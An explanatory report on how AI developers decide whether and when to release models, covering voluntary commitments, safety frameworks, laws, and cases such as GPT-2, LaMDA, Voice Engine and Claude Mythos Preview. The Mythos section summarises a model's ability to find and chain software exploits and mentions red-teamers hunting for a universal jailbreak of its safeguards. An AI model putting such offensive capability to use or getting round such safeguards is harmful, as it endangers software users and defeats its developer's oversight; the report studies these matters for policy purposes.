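# Company Norms and Legal Obligations in AI Release Decisions: What the Documented Cases Show

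## How a release decision is made, and how to tell what changed it

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

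Developers have handled release in very different ways. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and looked for harm between releases, a method known as staged release. Other models have gone only to selected customers, and some developers have announced a finished model without offering it to the general public (a withheld model). The reason for such a step matters as much as the step, though voluntary and legally required restraint can look identical from outside. If a company holds a model back because its managers think it right, the public is relying on developer virtue, meaning the company's own values and judgement, and new managers or a bad quarter could end the restraint. A delay required by statute depends much less on who runs the company.

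For a long time, developers had no common rules for releasing AI systems. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body that could set one. It concluded that the organisations building the systems largely decided for themselves. Legislators have since introduced some common rules.

### From trained model to product

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage. Solaiman's scheme makes finer distinctions about external access, with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through an API (a connection for customers' own software), downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included.

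A developer can stop a model before training is complete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. During training, hardly anyone outside the company knows enough to call for a halt.

Staff then start to use the model, often to speed up research on its successors, so a delay in public release does not necessarily delay use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's review before internal use begins. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe outside oversight of such use as limited. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use shapes later releases, because how a company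 uses its best model in research affects which later models exist, and when. It adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred, so a working internal system may escape legal duties altogether.

Written policy has its most direct effect during testing, which takes place before and during internal use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards as a result.

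Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts may contribute. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board sits above them. Not For Private Gain (2026) says this committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release, but such a power is hard to assess until a committee uses it. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have begun to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within.

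The first outside users are often a small group of trusted partners. Starting with them limits the harm a flaw can do, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), because few people have access and the developer, which still hosts the model, can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. The developer keeps most of that control when it sells access to the wider public, since it can limit how fast customers send requests, watch for risky behaviour and close accounts. A regulator or court can also order a company to suspend a service in its jurisdiction.

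Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Users can switch off content filters, and nobody can reliably track misuse. Weights can also leak before a planned release. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A model is therefore easiest to stop early in the release process, when the fewest outsiders know about it.

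### Four sources of pressure

Pressure on release decisions comes from unwritten norms, written company policy, government requests and legal obligations. An unwritten norm is a standard that people in a company hold themselves to and no outsider can enforce, such as a shared reluctance to release a model that did badly in testing. Written policy records such norms. A government request is an official demand that is not legally binding, though refusing it may still harm the company. A legal obligation is a duty under a statute, regulation, court ruling or official order, with a penalty for breach.

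Habit is easy to distinguish from statute, but company policies and government requests are harder to classify because either can become legally binding without a change in wording.

A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes company policies as "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place, and it delays deployment or even development until it has done so. The primer's example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer chooses that ability as a tripwire and tests for it, usually with tasks easier than the real thing, so that the warning comes early. If the model has the ability, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly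 unlikely to obtain them.

This mechanism is the same whether a developer adopts the commitment voluntarily or a regulator imposes it. Policies also differ in how much discretion they leave the company. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed the company either to pause or to "implement additional protocols" if safeguards were not ready in time, so a launch without a pause would not by itself have been a breach.

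OpenAI now maintains two frameworks. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements. The older Preparedness Framework contains the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Where the two overlap, a delay in release is partly the company's choice and partly a legal obligation.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

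The best-known legally non-binding promises to a government are the voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that President Joe Biden's administration announced on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on capabilities and limits. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, and to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. The other commitments covered sharing information, outside reporting of vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated content, researching societal risks and using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

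Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how the results of red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave) would affect deployment. For instance, senior managers were not required to see the results before making the decision. As written, the commitments allowed a company to find a serious danger, report it and launch anyway.

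In July the promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that trailed its competitors could launch a new flagship to which the testing promise did not apply. The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Anyone who credits the commitments with changing a release should first check that they covered the model.

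The agreements lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The signatories intended to keep their promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration followed up that October with the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, which is no longer in effect.

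The commitments may still have some legal force. Four days after the announcement, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers, and it has done so against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring European data. The article concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies some leeway, and that most of the agency's privacy cases end in settlements. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the agency later warned AI companies that they must honour commitments to customers wherever they made them. The FTC's focus has since narrowed to false claims about AI products, according to Mondaq's *The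 FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. That could in principle still include a false claim about safety testing.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the accord as formally adopting industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws.

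A workable rule is to classify the pressure by what an official could have done to the company on the day it decided. If an official could have penalized it for launching, the company was under a legal obligation, whatever the document was called. If the worst consequence was an angry phone call or a lost contract, the company faced only a request. The same safety framework can therefore count as company policy in 2024 and as part of a legal duty in 2026.

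### Six facts to establish about each case

Classifying the pressure does not prove that it had an effect. A company may cite its safety policy for a delay that it needed anyway. To judge a case one has to know:

- what the developer planned, preferably from a document older than the change;
- what changed (the date, the users, the features or the safeguards);
- how long the change lasted;
- which reason the company gave at the time, before hindsight could improve it;
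- what the change cost the company;
- which rival explanations fit the same facts.

Restraint is weak evidence of anything when a company gives up nothing by it. A company with no product ready, for example, loses little by promising to wait.

Four rival explanations recur. Competition can lead a company to launch a model sooner, or to hide it from imitators. A computing shortage can keep a developer from releasing a model it would otherwise sell, and rationing of its existing products is a sign of such a shortage. A company may also want publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. Finally, a company that fears future law may restrain itself in the hope of softening a bill or making it unnecessary, so a law can affect a decision before it is passed.

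The best way to separate these explanations is to compare launch dates for the same product in two jurisdictions. The model, the company and the state of the market are the same in both, so a difference in dates points to a local cause. Law is the obvious candidate, but translation or a small sales office can also slow a launch. The next best comparison is of one company before and after a rule took effect. The company's culture stays roughly constant, but its models grow more capable and its competitors change. Observing a second company that the rule doesn't cover over the same period helps to correct for that.

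An invented example shows the procedure. Larkfield, a fictional developer with a written safety framework, delays its new model.

| What to establish | Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Plan | Launch to paying customers in the United States and the EU on 1 March, according to an earlier roadmap |
| Change | A later launch, with a new filter against hacking requests |
| Length | United States: 12 April, 42 days late. EU: 10 May, 70 days late |
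| Reason given at the time | The safeguards needed more work |
| Cost | Six to ten weeks of sales, and one large customer lost to a competitor |
| Rival explanations | A new data centre opened on 5 April, three weeks late; a competitor launched on 20 March |

European rules are the leading explanation for the 28 days between the two launches, because a lack of computing power would normally have delayed both markets. The 42-day delay common to both markets is harder to explain. The new filter is the sort of safeguard that Larkfield's framework calls for, which supports the company's stated reason. The competitor's launch also supports it, because Larkfield then had a reason to hurry but waited another 23 days. However, Larkfield launched one week after its data centre opened, so it may have had to wait anyway. A dated test report showing that the model crossed the capability threshold in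 February, before the building work fell behind schedule, would strengthen the policy explanation. Law probably accounts for 28 days of the delay and written policy for up to 42, but the effect of the computing shortage remains unresolved.

### The limits of the record

Real cases are rarely this clear, and companies write most of the evidence. The main source for many launches is the system card, where a developer describes a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such documentation as uneven. Anthropic's risk report discusses unreleased models, but the company redacts the public version.

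Counting public cases also cannot establish how often developers hold back, because the cases that become public are not a representative sample. At the closed end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group inside the developer may know that a fully trained system exists. If the company cancels that system, no case enters the record. The same is true when staff oppose a launch in a meeting and are overruled. Companies have good reason to publicise restraint, while leaks and lawsuits tend to reveal a lack of it, and nobody knows how far these biases offset each other.

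Finally, motives are mixed, sometimes within a single announcement. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposes legislation and presents the company's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in that legislation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. That may well be true, but he is an interested party, and the announcement is consistent with concern for safety, a desire for publicity and attention to future law. Solaiman found that motives are also mixed in smaller decisions, such as when developers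 withhold technical details, which they may do because of competition, intellectual property and the risk of misuse all at once.

### When the main laws began to apply

The simplest way to check a claim that a law changed a release is to compare the release date with the date the legal duty took effect. If the duty was not yet in force, it could have affected the release only because the company anticipated it.

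- 25 May 2018: the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.
- 7 March 2024: the duties of the first designated large platforms under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.
- 1 January 2026: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which turned some of the developers' earlier promises into legal obligations, as the website TensorFeed noted.
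- 2 August 2026: the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- 1 January 2027: the start date of New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at frontier developers.

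## Models held back by the developer's own judgement

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and none of the AI-specific laws listed above applied before August 2025. A developer that held a model back before September 2023 was therefore following its own judgement, guided at most by a general statement of principles. Since then, developers have sometimes gone beyond their written policies. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld its most capable model and stated that its policy did not require this.

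### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening a user typed. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI judged about half of the samples reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models, but OpenAI released only a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

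OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). These were all predictions. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time for discussion. The closest thing to a rule was the 2018 OpenAI Charter, in which the company predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing but set no test for when that should happen.

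In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not announce a schedule for the four releases. According to MIT Technology Review, the company revised its position in May and began to call the process a staged release. By November it was referring to its "original staged release plan".

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
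| February | 124 million | The full model could help people deceive others on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small version, but many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; partners were still testing the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse; others had released larger models |

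(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts use those figures.)

In May OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions of GPT-2 privately with partners, and in August it named four research institutions among them. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of documents).

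The results were not very reassuring. In one group of Cornell's participants, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury team fine-tuned the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

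OpenAI gave several reasons in November for releasing the full model. One was a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public, and this made OpenAI more inclined to release it. The comparison is reasonable, but it covers only the last release. The medium version had scored 6.07, so the larger increase came with the August release. A company that always compares a new model with its previous one can make many small increases without ever assessing the total.

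OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Nine months without a visible incident was real evidence about the smaller models, which anyone could download, but weaker evidence about the full model, which only partners had.

By then OpenAI had largely lost control over whether models of this size became public. In August several other groups were still holding back their large models. The AI company Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the large versions of their text generator, GROVER, and the start-up AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its model. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters.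 Within days of OpenAI's August release, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. In November OpenAI noted that larger models were now public, and wrote that it had continued its staged release anyway to give the field one complete example to study.

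GPT-2 is a fairly clear case of a developer choosing to hold back a model, though the effect was modest. OpenAI delayed the full model by just under nine months, but the public had an equivalent after about six. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says the delay was meant to give time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, and studies by OpenAI's partners show that it used some of that time. Solaiman found no standard period for a staged release, and estimated that substantial research on social effects could take anywhere from several weeks to years.

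Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the initial reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, with many thinking that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract the media. OpenAI did get attention, and withholding the model gave up little revenue because the company had no commercial product at the time. However, a publicity stunt would hardly have needed four research partners or a detector. EFF, a US digital rights organisation, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

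OpenAI had chosen its own testers, set its own release stages and judged the results itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who receives early access, so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

### Google's LaMDA

Google kept its chatbots from the public for longer than OpenAI kept GPT-2, and gave less explanation. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a conversational model with 2.6 billion parameters, and wrote that they were not releasing a demonstration because it was difficult to make safe and unbiased. Google presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that two of the engineers behind the work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for outside access and that executives had refused, at least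 once because the program did not meet company standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

Google's AI Principles, published in 2018, called for systems that were safe and did not reinforce unfair bias. They set no score that a chatbot had to reach before launch, so managers decided case by case. Managers had reason to hesitate, because Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that enlarging LaMDA improved its conversation much more than its safety or factual accuracy. Training on examples rated by people helped with both, but the model still fell short of human performance. In August 2022 Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to a few narrow exercises, including a conversation about dogs.

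OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that at a Google staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, answered that the company had similar models but had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because people trust the answers they get from Google. Later that month, the *New York Times* reported that management had declared a "code red". In January, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical.

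Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Users in the EU waited until July because of privacy law. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so the underlying technology was much the same as before, and so were its faults. A launch advertisement contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tested Bard before its release had called it a pathological liar.

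Comparing Google before and after ChatGPT's release works unusually well because Google's principles were the same in March 2023 as in November 2022, no law had changed, and nobody had found that LaMDA was safer than previously thought. But a competitor now had a popular product. Competition may have brought the launch forward rather than caused it, since Google's managers told staff in December 2022 that they intended to put such models into products. Google also had a commercial reason for its earlier caution. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly, sometimes wrongly, put both the advertising and the search engine's reputation at risk. Holding back no longer protected that business once ChatGPT threatened it too.

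### OpenAI's Voice Engine

A company can also leave a product in testing without deciding against its release. OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It needs a 15-second recording of a person and can then read any text aloud in a similar voice. OpenAI used it for the preset voices in its own products and in late 2023 began private tests of the cloning function with a few partners. One helped people with speech impairments, and another, a hospital group, restored the voice of a patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. The partners had to get the consent of the people whose voices they copied and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI added a watermark, a hidden signal for tracing the audio.

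OpenAI described the system publicly on 29 March 2024 and wrote that it was not releasing it widely at that point. The company mentioned the risks of voice imitation in an election year. That January, a robocall with a cloned voice of President Biden had told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. OpenAI suggested that banks stop accepting voices as proof of identity and that developers block the cloning of prominent people, but it gave no conditions for a release and no date for deciding.

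TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had planned to offer its voice-cloning tool to up to 100 trusted developers from 7 March 2024, with a wider launch to follow, and had already set prices. A year later, the tool was still in preview. For few withheld models is there such good evidence that the developer changed its plans. The reason for the change is less certain. Fear of misuse fits the facts, as does fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Lack of demand fits less well, since the start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since 2023.

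OpenAI's restraint also had limited effect because anyone who wanted a cloned voice could buy one from another company, such as ElevenLabs, as the makers of the New Hampshire robocall had done. OpenAI avoided contributing to the misuse of cloned voices but could not prevent it. Because it had announced neither a deadline nor a test for release, outsiders could not tell whether it was still working on safeguards or had moved on to other products.

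### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to offer it to the public. Early training results had suggested that the model would be very capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, its first such review. After internal use began on 24 February, staff found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write code that uses them to break into or take over a computer.

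According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft announcement that had leaked earlier through a badly configured website already contained a warning that models of this kind would outpace defenders. Anthropic was therefore already concerned about hacking when it wrote the draft. No public document shows that Anthropic ever planned to put this model on general sale, so it is difficult to say what the restriction changed.

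#### The evidence of danger

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved all 35 puzzles used from Cybench, a set of competition hacking puzzles, in each of ten trials. The test therefore could not measure further progress. On a larger test of reproducing known flaws in real software, the model succeeded in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

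In a more revealing test, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors. In all, it used four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

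Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three projects have since fixed these flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that this ability to build complete attacks from separate flaws had worried Anthropic most and was one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout.

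Most of this comes from the company itself, but a government body also tested the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems it already had access to.

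#### Who got the model

Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to search their systems for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. The terms restricted the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored use but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders testing a system make much the same requests as attackers probing it. It promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

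Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. About 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join, many of them in power, water and healthcare. By then, verifying and fixing flaws had become the slow part of the work, and a head start of a few months is less useful if repairs take longer than that.

#### A decision outside the written policy

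Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy, the company's safety framework, deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. In the body of the card, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low in each of these areas. It covered hacking in a separate chapter and named it as the main reason for the restriction.

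So the company's best-known safety policy would have allowed it to sell the model. Readers could credit the people who made the decision or fault the policy, which did not cover the danger they were most worried about. The footnote also leaves open a smaller question, whether legal caution or official concern played some part in the decision. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for legal purposes, includes a billion dollars of financial damage in its definition of catastrophic risk, and a large cyberattack could cause that much. The footnote does not mention this framework. The company was also talking to US officials about the model.

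#### Was the danger real?

Two days after the later general release, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. The research group combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traced that claim partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to tests so easy that both models came near the maximum score.

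Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily inspected data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, and that wide availability would have forced software makers to fix flaws much faster.

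This supports Anthropic's stated reason, since exploits were its main worry, but it does not show that nine weeks of restriction prevented any attacks. GPT-5.5 had launched without a catastrophe. The AI Security Institute found that both models had clearly exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing, so Anthropic was ahead of its competitors but was not the only company with such a model.

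#### Running cost and publicity

Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had given investors a different explanation for the delay, which was that Anthropic lacked computing power. OpenAI was not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible. After the free usage ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which suggests that the model is expensive to run. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes an analyst's argument that AI has brought back the cost of serving each additional user, which most internet companies could ignore. When Anthropic launched a model of the same class in June, it rationed use by giving subscribers only two weeks at no extra charge, after which they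 would have to pay for usage until the company had more capacity.

The June launch also weakens this explanation, because Anthropic was short of capacity then too and managed the shortage through prices and limits, as it could have done in April. A shortage would explain why Anthropic sold less of the model, but not why it gave the model to maintainers of open-source software and restricted its use to cybersecurity. Computing costs probably made the decision easier, but only internal capacity plans from March could show whether they made it necessary.

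The suspicion that Anthropic's warnings were publicity is harder to test. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an early sceptic who complained that outsiders could not check a model they were not allowed to use. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathised with people who regard the warnings as marketing, given that the company released a version of the supposedly too dangerous model two months later. The institute's tests partly answer the first complaint. The release did not contradict the warning, because Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had suitable safeguards, though the announcement was still excellent advertising.

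#### The general release

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In Fable 5, separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, without the restrictions on hacking. Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US government directive. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

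Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards a general release would require. It had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it launched were, by its own account, stricter than ideal, and sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Anthropic seems to have given up precision for the time being, which let it launch sooner without necessarily accepting more risk.

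Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards were strong. Outside testers, who were offered rewards for success, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as though it had no safeguards. However, the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. On 2 June, it had predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. New safeguards made the launch possible, and competition is a likely reason Anthropic wanted to launch quickly.

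### What ended the restraint

| Model | How long the developer held it back | What ended the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Just under 9 months, from announcement to full release | Little sign of misuse, and equivalent models from others |
| LaMDA | 22 months, from announcement to the opening of Bard | A competitor's success |
| Voice Engine | At least a year beyond the planned launch | Nothing, as of March 2025 |
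| Claude Mythos Preview | 63 days, from announcement to the sale of Fable 5 | New safeguards, probably with some pressure from competitors |

None of these delays ended solely because of evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 came closest, but by November 2019 anyone could download a similar model, so a bad result from one of OpenAI's partners could have changed little. Google launched with known faults. Anthropic restricted what most customers could do with its model; it did not find that the model was less dangerous than it had thought. In October 2026 Anthropic still required security professionals to apply for access with fewer restrictions, so its restraint on the most dangerous uses had continued for months after the 63 days ended.

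The length of a delay is a poor measure of how seriously a company took the danger. Anthropic had the strongest evidence of possible harm and the shortest delay, but it spent the time building safeguards and helping others fix their software. Voice Engine stayed in preview much longer while people bought the same service from a competitor.

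## Written safety policies that delayed or changed a release

OpenAI and Google had no written test for when to release GPT-2 or LaMDA. A company with a safety framework sets such a test before it knows which model will reach the capability threshold or how much a delay will cost. The clearest cases so far are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which went on sale in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026.

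### How a threshold controls a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model goes through five steps before release.

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a warning score fixed in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what it can do.
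2. The Safety Advisory Group compares the results with two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at Critical creates a danger without precedent. If the results are unclear, the group can ask experts to investigate further.
3. A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. At High, OpenAI must have protections against misuse ready before release. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.
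4. Staff report on how well the safeguards work. The group then recommends release, more testing or better safeguards.
5. The company's leaders decide, and can limit the release to certain users or features.

The group has to use its judgement throughout. A warning score informs its finding but does not determine it. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower limit on what users may later get the model to do.

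OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. Company leaders appoint the advisory group's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the release decision. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose a majority of the directors. In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). These powers help the Trust inspect the company's reasoning, but it would still have to work through the board to stop a launch.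 At both companies, then, the person responsible for the business also has the main say on whether a model is safe enough to release.

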